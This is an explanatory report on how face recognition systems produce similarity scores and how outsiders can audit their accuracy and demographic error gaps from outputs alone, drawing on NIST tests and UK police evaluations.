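# Overseeing and auditing face recognition from its outputs alone

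## What a face recognition system shows its users, and what stays hidden

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list from another photograph, and produces a score that estimates how alike the two faces are. A person or other software then uses the score to decide whether both photographs show the same individual. Phones use this method to unlock, border gates use it to check passports, and police forces use it to identify people on CCTV. British forces run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Police cameras in England and Wales also scanned 4.6 million passing faces during 2024, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology.

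The people who act on a face recognition system's results see very little of how it produced them. A police officer receives an alert, or a ranked list of similar-looking faces. The company that wrote the software keeps its workings secret, and publishing them would explain less than one might hope. Anyone who wants to know whether the software is accurate, or whether a particular match is right, has to work mostly from its outputs, and so needs to know what they mean. A score of 0.9, for example, does not mean a 90% chance that the match is correct, although that is the most natural way to read it.

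### From photograph to score

In one case in the factsheet, a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran a face search on CCTV images, some of them from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. The image of the unknown person, such as a CCTV still, is called the probe. The gallery is the set of stored images of known people that the software searches. The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records.

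The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by advisers to the US government on science, divides the software into three parts. The first is a detector, which finds the face in the image, straightens it, and shrinks it to a small square, typically 112 to 256 pixels a side. Pores and individual hairs disappear at that size. An operator looking at a sharp photograph may therefore see a mole on the cheek that is missing from the smaller image the software used.

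The feature extractor comes next. Today it is a deep neural network, a long chain of calculations whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. The first layer of the network averages and combines pixels into coarse patterns. Each later layer processes the previous layer's output in a similar way, and the last layer produces a list of numbers called the template. The developer sets the weights by training the network on labelled photographs of anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. Training adjusts the weights until photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.

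The comparator then takes two templates and measures how far apart they lie, as if each were a point in a space with many dimensions. For templates *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, one common measure is the straight-line distance:

√[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Other systems use the angle between the two templates. Either way, the software converts the distance into a similarity score, and by industry convention a higher score means the templates are more alike.

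What the user sees depends on the last step, when the system applies a threshold, the score above which it reports a match. The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the vendor's recommendation. A phone compares one pair of templates and either unlocks or doesn't. A search usually compares the probe with every template in the gallery, sorts the scores, and returns the highest as a candidate list. A sizable minority of search algorithms take shortcuts instead, and the National Academies note that their scores differ from those of a series of one-to-one comparisons. An auditor who re-runs a disputed pair on its own could therefore get a different score from the one in the case file, even if nobody made a mistake.

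### Two kinds of question, two kinds of timing

Unlocking a phone is verification, a one-to-one comparison to determine whether two images show the same person. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from NIST (the US standards institute, which also runs the main public tests of this software), explains that the phone stores a template when its owner sets it up, makes a new one at each attempt to unlock, and opens if the score between the two clears the threshold. The bus case was identification, a one-to-many search to determine whether a person is in a gallery and, if so, who it is.

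Identification can happen live or afterwards. In live use, a camera on a police van scans people walking down a high street and compares each face with a watchlist, the gallery for that operation. An alert goes to officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. POST reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live systems by March 2026, some with a threshold of 0.6. In retrospective use, as in the bus case, police search for a face from a stored image after the event. South Wales and Gwent police also have a phone app that falls between the two. An officer photographs someone who can't or won't give a name and searches for the face on the spot. One such search identified a missing 15-year-old.

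### The four error rates

Verification and identification each go wrong in two ways, which gives four error rates. Their definitions use the terms mated pair, meaning two images of the same person, and non-mated pair, meaning two images of different people.

- False match rate (FMR) = non-mated pairs that score above the threshold ÷ all non-mated pairs
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = mated pairs that score below the threshold ÷ all mated pairs
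- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone above the threshold ÷ all searches for absent people
- False negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people present in the gallery that fail to return them ÷ all searches for present people

The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are calculated over pairs of images, while the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and false negative identification rate (FNIR) are calculated over whole searches. One search of a large gallery involves a huge number of pairs, each with a small chance of a false match, so a system with a tiny FMR can still have a substantial FPIR.

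The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that runs face searches on the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them police custody photographs. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.8, with counts calculated from the laboratory's rounded percentages.

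| Person in the probe | Searches | Correct result | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the gallery | 3,513 | about 3,478 returned the right person | about 35 did not | FNIR ≈ 1.0% |
| Not in the gallery | 3,914 | about 3,808 returned nobody | about 106 returned somebody | FPIR ≈ 2.7% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. At 0.9 the software returned no false positives but missed about 8% of the people who were present. At 0.7 it missed almost nobody but returned a stranger in about a third of the searches for people who were absent. The photographs were good, mostly front-on and in focus, so these figures are a poor guide to how the software would perform on blurred CCTV.

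The meaning of a published rate depends on its denominator. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were true, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. The ten wrong alerts are about 0.5% of all alerts, so the 0.0003% figure only works if the denominator is something like three million faces that passed the cameras. A person who has just been stopped would presumably care more about the 0.5%, which is the share of alerts that were wrong.

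### Why a score is not a probability

No standard sets the range or distribution of similarity scores. The National Academies list vendors whose scores run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3, and from 0.6 to 0.9. Some products spread their scores smoothly across the scale, while others put nearly all of them at one end or the other, so a score of 0.85 could mean a strong match on one system and a weak match on another.

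In UK tests on identical photographs, two products gave scores on very different scales. Cognitec's useful thresholds lay between 0.7 and 0.9. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that Idemia's scores for two images of the same person ran from 3,981 to 18,922, while the best-scoring strangers reached between 1,077 and 3,051.

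Comparing scores from two products is riskier when they appear to share a scale, because the user sees no sign of a mistake. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, lists the scores four algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair 0.4118, and a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it 0.562. Paravision's score was lower but indicated a strong match, since fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high on its scale. About one in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high as 0.562 on NEC's scale, and the pair counted as a failed match.

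Some vendors tie their scores to a false match rate (FMR). Aware's *Comparison Scores*, a product manual, describes a scale on which 6 corresponds to an FMR of one in a million and 7 to one in ten million. This is an improvement, but the score still isn't the probability that the match is right. If a gallery contains a million people, none of them the person in the searched photo, on average one will score 6 or more by chance.

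The chance that a match is right also depends on how likely the person was to be in the gallery, which can't be worked out from the two photographs being compared. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the software performs as Cognitec's did at a threshold of 0.8. If 900 of the people they are looking for are in the gallery, the software finds about 891 of them and returns a stranger for about 3 of the 100 who aren't, so nearly every match is right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are in the gallery, it finds about 10 and returns strangers for about 27 of the other 990, so most of the matches are wrong even though the software and threshold are the same.

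Scores also depend on the quality of the photographs. A badly focused picture of the right person can score as low as a clear picture of the wrong one, so a low score doesn't rule anybody out. Very poor images can also score high against the wrong person, as Grother shows with a face only 32 by 24 pixels.

### Why a search with no threshold always finds somebody

Police investigations often use no threshold. The system returns the most similar faces in the gallery, however low their similarity scores, up to a number set by policy. Grother gives an example of eight candidates whose scores fall from 3.142 to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would have left one face on the list, but without it the user sees all eight, including some that the software rates as barely alike.

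The search returns a full page of candidates even if the person on the CCTV has never had a police photograph taken. Every candidate is then wrong, so the FPIR for such searches is 100% by construction. In any search, the top candidate is only the most similar face in the gallery.

Listing the top candidates without a score threshold can preserve useful leads. The National Academies describe a search of 12 million photographs with a heavily blurred probe, in which one algorithm ranked the true match 16th and another ranked it 42nd. Any threshold high enough to exclude strangers would probably have excluded the true match too. But a human reviewer must reject 15 or 41 plausible strangers before reaching the right face, and reviewers also make many mistakes.

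Systems with an adjustable threshold can produce a similar result. Grother describes how this works with the search company Clearview AI. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, but the user can lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads. An investigator who later receives one of those leads would want to know that the first search returned nothing, but can't tell this from the photograph alone.

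### What stays hidden, and from whom

Face recognition used to be easier to interpret. In Woodrow Bledsoe's 1960s system, a person marked landmarks on each photograph by hand, and the computer compared 20 distances derived from them, such as the width of the mouth. If two faces failed to match, a user could look up which distances disagreed. Modern systems use a neural network whose layers represent the face increasingly abstractly, and the numbers in the final template don't correspond to parts such as the nose or jawline. Even the engineers who built the system can't easily tell which features produced a particular score, and access to every weight would not by itself explain why two faces scored 0.83.

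Vendors keep other things hidden by choice, treating the network's design, the training data and the training goals as trade secrets. Outside testers mostly accept this. NIST describes its benchmarks as black-box tests, meaning it submits images and records outputs without access to the code. For the UK test of Idemia's algorithm, the company supplied a script that encoded the photographs and ran the searches, and the National Physical Laboratory worked from the scores.

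The software version is a more mundane detail that can stay hidden, but it may matter more in practice. For one vendor that the National Academies tracked from 2017, error rates roughly halved each year, so a good test result for this year's release does not show how well a copy that a police force bought in 2019 performs. Templates can carry a version number for record-keeping, but an alert or candidate list can reach its reader without one. Public test reports also differ in how precisely they identify the software. The laboratory's report on the Police National Database gives the version of Cognitec's product as 5.5, while its report on Idemia identifies the algorithm only by its maker and the government service that will use it.

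The table gives the usual position in police use, though contracts, force policies and courts can all change individual entries.

| Who | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who runs the search | The probe, the alert or ranked candidates, often the scores | Why a face scored as it did; the error rate for images like this one |
| Investigator | The match that the operator passed on, and the rest of the evidence in the case | Often the rejected candidates, the threshold and the software version |
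| Outside auditor | Outputs for the test images that the auditor submits; logs and case files if the force hands them over | Weights and training data; who the people in real searches actually were |
| Person matched | In live use, signs near the camera and the officer who stops them; in retrospective use, often nothing until police make contact | The probe, the score, the threshold and the other candidates |

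The last row covers people in quite different positions. A false match by a live system affects a passer-by, who can at least see the camera van. In a retrospective search, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match affects someone in the gallery, whom police once photographed on arrest and who may never have been near the scene. The government's factsheet describes signs and social media posts to warn the public about live cameras, but no notice of any kind for people whose photographs come up in a retrospective search.

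## Testing accuracy without access to the software's internals

Anyone who can submit photographs to a face recognition system and read its scores can measure how often it makes mistakes, without seeing the code. The tester submits pictures of people whose identities are known and counts the errors. The hard part is finding pictures that resemble the ones the system will process in use, and enough of them to estimate the rate of errors that may happen once in a million comparisons.

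### Running a test step by step

Suppose a police force is considering software that would search CCTV stills of shoplifters against 200,000 custody photographs. A test might go as follows.

1. The force writes down the use it wants to test: which cameras, which gallery, and what threshold or length of candidate list. It also decides what error rates it would accept, before anybody has seen a result and has a reason to move the pass mark.
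2. It collects images of people whose identities it knows for certain. Volunteers who walk through a shop in front of its normal cameras are a good source. Old case files are tempting, but if face recognition helped to name the suspects, the files will mostly contain images on which face recognition works.
3. It pairs each CCTV still with the same volunteer's portrait for the mated pairs, and with other volunteers' portraits for the non-mated ones. The portraits should be about as old as typical custody photographs, since ageing makes matching harder. To test whole searches, the force puts some volunteers' portraits in the gallery and leaves others out.
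4. It runs every pair or search on the version and settings it would actually use, and saves all the scores, including the low ones. If the software can't find a face in a picture of somebody it should recognise, that counts as a miss.
5. It looks at the oddest results. Very high scores between supposedly different people can come from labelling mistakes, with one person stored under two names, or from twins and siblings. Grother gives both as causes of apparent false matches in a gallery of 12 million mugshots.
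6. It computes the error rates at the operating threshold. If 30 of 1,000 mated pairs score below it, the FNMR is 3%. If 5 of 500,000 non-mated pairs score above it, the FMR is one in 100,000.
7. It reports how far each rate could be from the truth, given the number of people in the test.

Because the force saved every score, it can work out the error rates at any other threshold without running the test again.

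### How many photographs are enough

A test that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true FMR is *p*, and the tester runs *n* independent non-mated comparisons, the chance of seeing no false match at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the FMR is below *p*, the tester needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

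To show with 95% confidence that a system's false match rate (FMR) is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million independent comparisons without a false match. Each false match raises the number required.

| False matches seen | Independent comparisons needed to show an FMR below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

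A few thousand people can form millions of non-mated pairs, but those pairs aren't independent. If 2,000 people supply one photograph each, they form 2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 = 1,999,000 pairs, and about 2,450 people would form 3 million. Each of the 2,000 people appears in 1,999 pairs, so one man with a common sort of face, or a badly blurred photograph, can produce a cluster of false matches. The pairs would be fully independent only if each person appeared once, and then 2,000 people would make just 1,000 pairs. With no errors among 1,000 pairs, the tester could claim only that the FMR is below 0.3%. The full set of pairs is equivalent to somewhere between 1,000 and 2 million independent pairs, and the formula can't be used to work out where in that range it falls.

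The usual remedy is to resample by person. A computer draws 2,000 names at random from the original 2,000, putting each name back after drawing it, so some people come up several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the FMR, counting each person's comparisons as many times as that person was drawn. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the range to report.

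Resampling people can give a much wider range than treating the pairs as independent. Suppose the test found 20 false matches in 2 million pairs, and 15 of them involved the same man. Treating the pairs as independent would give a range of about 12 to 31 false matches per 2 million. But about 37% of the resamples leave that man out and contain only about five false matches, while roughly a quarter include him at least twice and typically contain 35 or more.

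When a test of 2,000 people finds no errors, resampling the results can't support a claimed error rate of one in a million, because every resample will also contain no errors. The tester has to either recruit more people or drop the claim and report zero errors from 2,000 people.

Misses are more common than false matches, so measuring them takes a smaller sample. If volunteers walk past a live camera 400 times and the system misses 40 of those passes, the miss rate is 10%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points, which puts the true rate between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many passes.

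That calculation also assumes that the passes are independent. If the 400 passes came from 20 volunteers walking past 20 times each, and the system missed the same two people every time, the result is 2 failures among 20 people, which gives a 95% range of about 1% to 32%. Narrowing that range would take more volunteers, rather than more passes by the same ones.

### The NIST programme

Few customers can collect millions of photographs, so most rely at least partly on NIST. Its tests used to be called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), and many contracts and brochures still use that name. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the institute has split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and a second programme, which covers other image analysis, such as judging photo quality or estimating age.

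Entry is free and open to developers worldwide. A developer sends NIST a compiled copy of its algorithm, which NIST runs on photographs that the developer doesn't have. According to NIST's report for 2018, that year's entrants were the research laboratories of commercial suppliers and one university. The results published that November covered 127 algorithms from 41 developers, according to NIST's later update. NIST has since set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for developers who want to join the one-to-many test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

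The one-to-many test in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses photographs including police mugshots, webcam pictures, side views and images from visa applications and borders. It scores searches in two ways. One has no threshold, so the right person only has to appear among the top candidates. The other sets a threshold strict enough to avoid returning strangers. The second is harder, and a vendor can quote whichever figure looks better.

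The French company Idemia held the strongest position in August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm came first in every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million people, and first in matching visa photographs to border photographs, where it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. But *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes narrowing gaps between vendors. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*).

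Idemia's announcement gives rankings but no error rates, and the top vendors' error rates are now so small that rankings can mislead. In July 2024, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported an FNIR of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, at an FPIR of one in 1,000. A vendor that cut its misses by 40% from that rate would avoid six misses in every 10,000 searches for people who are in the gallery, and a police force would probably gain more from a better camera.

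First place also depends on the category. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* reported that, in the January 2024 results, NEC ranked first on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, with 99.88% accuracy, but third on a gallery of 16 million. The Chinese company SenseTime ranked first on the larger gallery, and another Chinese company, Cloudwalk, ranked first on faces in full profile.

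Grother tested how much the software had improved by putting his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms, using later photographs of himself and one from the year before. By 2026 they could rank him first from a picture in heavy shadow and from a full profile taken ten years after the portrait. With another picture he didn't appear in the top 50, and with one more only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. A test of one man's face is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does show that a leading algorithm no longer needs a neat front-on photograph.

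### Why a vendor's NIST result may not fit the customer's system

The algorithm NIST tested may not be the one for sale, since NIST's 2018 report describes the entries as prototypes. It may also be newer than the customer's copy. Grother recommends contracts that make it easy to replace the algorithm. A police force could ask the vendor to state in writing which NIST entry, if any, matches the product the force uses.

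Accuracy also depends on the software's settings. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police work, but a sheriff's office that used the software said it set no threshold at all. Two police forces could run identical software on identical photographs and get very different results, and a published error rate would apply to at most one of them.

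The biggest gap is usually in the images. Ho and colleagues point out that even NIST's "in the wild" photographs came from photojournalists and amateur photographers, and NIST cropped them before the algorithms received them. Labeled Faces in the Wild, another benchmark that vendors like to quote, comes with a warning from its creators that no result on it can show that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose. It includes few women and few images with poor lighting or low resolution.

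The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 for cooperative uses such as unlocking a phone, and says accuracy is much lower and harder to measure on surveillance images. Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

NIST also tests algorithms on video of people who aren't cooperating with the camera, but a customer buys a whole system of cameras, settings and staff. Grother's slides put a programmer's "not" sign in front of both "certification" and "procurement", which presumably means that a good NIST result doesn't certify a product and isn't enough to decide a purchase.

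### Laboratory tests and street tests

A laboratory test runs stored photographs through the software. Testers can try ten products on the same images, make millions of comparisons, and repeat the test the next year. An operational test uses the real cameras in the real place, with people moving through it. It is slower and harder to control, but it reveals problems that stored photographs can't, such as a camera that points into the sun every afternoon.

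Testing on the street is particularly useful for live systems because police records can reveal false alerts but not misses. After an alert, officers stop the person and check. If a wanted man walks past and the system raises no alert, nobody knows he was there.

Testers can measure misses by putting volunteers on the watchlist. They add the volunteers' photographs to a list of realistic size, send them past the camera at recorded times, mixed in with the crowd, and compare the alerts with the record. Every recorded pass without an alert is a miss. Testers use the passing public to measure false alerts, because only a crowd could be large enough. For example, to show that a system's false positive rate is no higher than the Metropolitan Police's figure of 0.0003%, a test would need a million faces without a single false alert.

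Volunteers are an imperfect substitute for people who want to avoid the police. They know where the camera is and tend to walk towards it with their heads up, so the test can understate misses unless some of them wear hats, look at their phones or walk behind taller people. Using watchlist photographs taken that same morning also makes the system look more accurate than it would in real use, where the photographs may be years old. Results from a bright street in June are weak evidence of how accurate the system will be on the same street on a December evening.

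Using both kinds of test makes sense, because laboratory tests can narrow down the products and a street trial can check that the chosen one works where it will be used. Laboratory tests alone would be a reasonable basis for choosing a passport gate but not a camera van, because at a passport gate the lighting is steady and people want the match to succeed.

### The Stanford protocol for a new setting

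Ho and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop at Stanford University in May 2020. It gives customers a protocol for finding out whether a product will work in a setting where nobody has tested it. They blame disappointing results on "domain shift", where the customer's images differ from those the vendor used for training and testing, and "institutional shift", where staff use the results differently even if the images are identical.

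To deal with domain shift, the protocol first asks vendors to publish their training and test images, or at least a large random sample. Because a vendor could show only flattering images, it can also publish a hash of every image, a short code that reveals nothing about the picture. The customer then picks hashes at random, and the vendor must show the matching images.

Comparing images only shows a customer that its own pictures are different. To find out how much the difference affects accuracy, the customer has to run the software on its own images of people whose identities are known. For a door entry system, that means pictures of the people who have access, taken by the camera above that door and labelled with their names. Under the protocol, vendors should provide an interface for this testing, and customers should hold some images back for the final test and set pass marks before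 the system goes live.

For institutional shift, the authors recommend experiments on the people who use the results:

- Tell a random half of reviewers that software picked the candidate, and tell the others nothing. If the first group accepts more matches, its members are trusting the software too much.
- Shuffle the confidence scores at random, to see whether reviewers pay attention to them.
- Leave a random share of decisions to the old method, without face recognition, and compare the results.

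Ho and colleagues prefer these to counting arrests or convictions, which could rise only because people believed the software. But shuffled scores in a real case could send officers to the wrong home, so the second experiment belongs in training exercises.

The paper describes the purchase contract as the best way to make this testing happen. A buyer can refuse to purchase the product until it passes a test on the customer's own images, or can run a pilot first. US Customs and Border Protection ran a pilot at border crossings that compared face recognition with iris scans and fingerprints, which also tested whether face recognition was the right choice.

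Under the protocol, vendors must disclose their training images and allow testing on the customer's images. Disclosure looks much harder to obtain, and the paper acknowledges that privacy and intellectual property may prevent it. Testing needs only an interface and some work. However, the protocol lets the customer choose how many images to use, and a police force that used only 50 would learn very little about false matches. The paper also includes a dissenting view that accuracy is a side issue and that police should not use the technology at all.

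### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Ho and colleagues want vendors to treat any change to the model, its training data or its settings as a new release, with notes detailed enough for customers to decide whether to test again. Most updates improve overall accuracy, but a new version may also distribute its scores differently. A threshold of 0.8 that let through one stranger in 100,000 might then let through one in 10,000, and nothing on the operator's screen would show the change.

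The simplest retest runs the old and new versions on a set of images that the customer has kept from the vendor. Suppose the old version missed 50 people in 1,000 searches and the new one missed 40. Treated as results from two separate tests, these totals could easily differ by luck. But both versions searched for the same faces, so the tester can set aside the searches where they agreed. If the new version found 14 people whom the old one missed, and missed only 4 whom the old one found, the improvement is probably real. When two versions are equally good, a split at least that lopsided in either direction occurs only about 3% of the time.

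Cloud software can change without the customer installing anything. A simple precaution is to submit the same few dozen image pairs every week and compare the scores with last week's. The same version should normally give the same pair the same score, so if many scores shift at once, something has changed and the full test should be repeated.

### Altering a photograph to look for reasons

Error rates describe a system's performance over many faces, but a person whom the software has matched wants to know why. A black-box tester can look for clues by changing the probe slightly, running it again and watching the score. A common method is to slide a small grey square across the face and record how much the score falls at each position, which produces a map of the areas that affect the score most. Testers can also crop out the hair, remove the glasses with editing software, or brighten or blur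 the image.

These experiments are good at exposing fragile matches. If a pair scores just above the threshold but falls below it when the tester brightens the probe slightly or moves the crop by a few pixels, the match depended on incidental details of the photograph. The experiments can also show when the software relies on something other than the face. An investigator should know, for example, if two men match only when both wear the same heavy glasses.

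Tests that use only the software's outputs are much worse at explaining why a score changed. If a tester covers the eyebrows with a grey square, the score may fall only because the network wasn't trained on pictures like that. Covering part of a face can also disrupt the step that finds and straightens it, which affects every later step. Features also work in combination, so covering the eyebrows and the nose separately might have no effect, while covering both prevents a match. A rising score doesn't necessarily mean that the tester has found a true resemblance either. Grother shows that false matches become more common as faces turn away from the camera.

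A tester can help establish whether a drop in score is unusual by making the same change to other pairs. Suppose a disputed pair scores 0.83, and covering the eyebrows lowers the score to 0.76. If the same square lowers the scores of 200 pairs known to show the same person by an average of 0.07, the drop is typical and isn't evidence that this match depends unusually on the eyebrows. This comparison is worth making before anyone shows a heat map to a jury, because such maps explain far less than they appear to.

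Even a careful experiment shows only how one version of the software changes its score for one pair of photographs in response to the changes the tester thought to make. It can't show whether the photographs are of the same person, because the score for a true match from a poor CCTV still may drop sharply with slight blurring, while the score for a false match between two brothers may stay high whatever the tester tries.

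## Testing whether errors fall more on some groups

A face recognition system can have a low average error rate and still make most of its mistakes on the same kinds of people, because groups with few errors bring the average down. Researchers call a difference in error rates between groups, such as ethnic groups, sexes or age bands, a demographic differential. An outsider can measure one from the system's scores, without access to its internals, using the same method as any other accuracy test. The tester must also know which group each person belongs to and find enough people in each group, and these two requirements cause most of the difficulty.

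### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, but non-mated pairs (images of two different people) score higher on average in some groups than in others. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in two groups, with an average of 0.30 in group A and 0.36 in group B. Nobody would notice that difference by looking at individual scores. But a threshold of 0.6 is 3 standard deviations above A's average and only 2.4 above B's, so about 0.13% of A's pairs score above it, compared with 0.82% of B's, which is about six times the rate.

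Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the rates to about 0.003% for group A and 0.034% for group B. The difference between them has almost vanished, but B's rate is now more than ten times A's. A stricter threshold tends to shrink the absolute difference while increasing the ratio, so people can disagree about whether the same change reduced the bias.

The usual explanation for higher similarity scores between strangers in a group is training data. A network trained on few faces from a group learns little about what distinguishes them, so it gives strangers from that group similar templates. NIST found in 2019 that algorithms from Chinese developers produced few false positives on East Asian faces, on which most other algorithms did badly. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the developers hadn't published what they trained on.

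The makeup of the gallery also affects who is falsely matched. Systems mostly confuse a face with others of the same sex, ethnicity and rough age, so if a watchlist has 900 young men and 20 older women, a young man who walks past has many more chances of being falsely matched than an older woman does.

False negatives depend more on the quality of the photographs than false positives do. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright street can underexpose dark skin, and one that sets it for a dim corridor can overexpose pale skin. Children's faces change quickly, so their stored photographs go out of date. Better lighting and newer photographs prevent many of these false negatives, but they do much less to reduce false positives, which can differ between groups even when every picture is sharp.

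The two kinds of error also hurt different people. A false positive can put the wrong person under suspicion. A false negative locks someone out of a phone or delays them at a passport gate, but in a police search it mostly helps the person the police are looking for. "Bias" can therefore mean that a system wrongly flags one group more often, or that it correctly catches one group more often, and British police have had to deal with both.

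### Measuring the gap

The tester should choose the groups before seeing any results, and include combinations such as Black women alongside broader groups such as Black people and women. Labels can come from what people say about themselves, from official records, or from someone judging skin tone in a photograph, and these sources won't always agree. Broad labels can hide problems. For example, British police data puts Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people in a single Asian category, so the average would partly hide a fault that affected only one of these groups.

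The two people in each non-mated pair should come from the same group, since such pairs are harder to tell apart. If a test pairs everybody with everybody across six groups of equal size, only about one pair in six is of this kind. Suppose one in 10,000 same-group pairs produces a false match, and pairs from different groups almost never do. The pooled rate is then about one in 60,000. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, but it would be of little use to someone who wants to know how often the software confuses two young Asian men.

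Each group's rate needs an interval as well. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 searches for absent people in each of two groups, with a different person in every search.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10 | 200 |
| FPIR | 0.1% | 2% |
| 95% interval | 0.05% to 0.18% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

Group B's false positive rate is 20 times group A's, though the data are compatible with a ratio from about 11 to 38. B also had 190 more false positives. A report should give both the ratio and the rates. If a better algorithm cut both rates a thousandfold, the ratio would still be 20, but B's rate would be one in 50,000 and the gap would matter much less to the public.

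Now suppose that group B had supplied only 50 searches. The tester would expect one false positive but would see none 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and so would miss the twentyfold gap. Even with 150 searches, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Smaller gaps take far more searches to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, the tester needs roughly 8,000 searches in each group.

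Testers usually ask whether a gap is statistically significant, which by convention means that a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the groups really had the same error rate. Small tests rarely find significant gaps, so a rule that passes a system whenever no gap is significant makes it easier to pass by testing fewer people. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. Testing many groups can also produce false positives, since among twenty comparisons between groups that don't differ, one will on average look significant.

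### From Gender Shades to NIST

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the subject famous with *Gender Shades* (2018). They ran 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed each person's sex. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In a follow-up audit in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of them. Public embarrassment seems to have pushed the companies named in the first study to improve.

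Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so these results don't measure how often software confuses two people. NIST studied that in a report at the end of 2019, prompted by *Gender Shades*, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST ran 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False positive rates commonly differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. The algorithms also varied a great deal, so a buyer has to look up the particular product. NIST now keeps a regularly updated table of each algorithm's false match rate in its one-to-one test, broken down by sex, age and region of birth.

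### The Police National Database test

In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. The 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from acting agencies and the police cadets and reported their own ethnicity. The probes were custody-style portraits, phone pictures, camera photographs and selfies, some with sunglasses or sunhats. To keep the gallery balanced, the laboratory filled it with about 30,000 custody photographs from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men.

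With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for groups to differ. Differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rates were about 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as reported in the press and confirmed in the full report. The table breaks the results down further. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that returned the right person, or 100% minus the FNIR.

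| Group | Volunteers | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.7 | Hit rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 82 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 53 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
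| Black men | 51 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 83.0% |

The 5.5% false positive rate for Black people averages two very different figures. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, which was lower than the rate for Asian women or Asian men. Rates also varied by age, with 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

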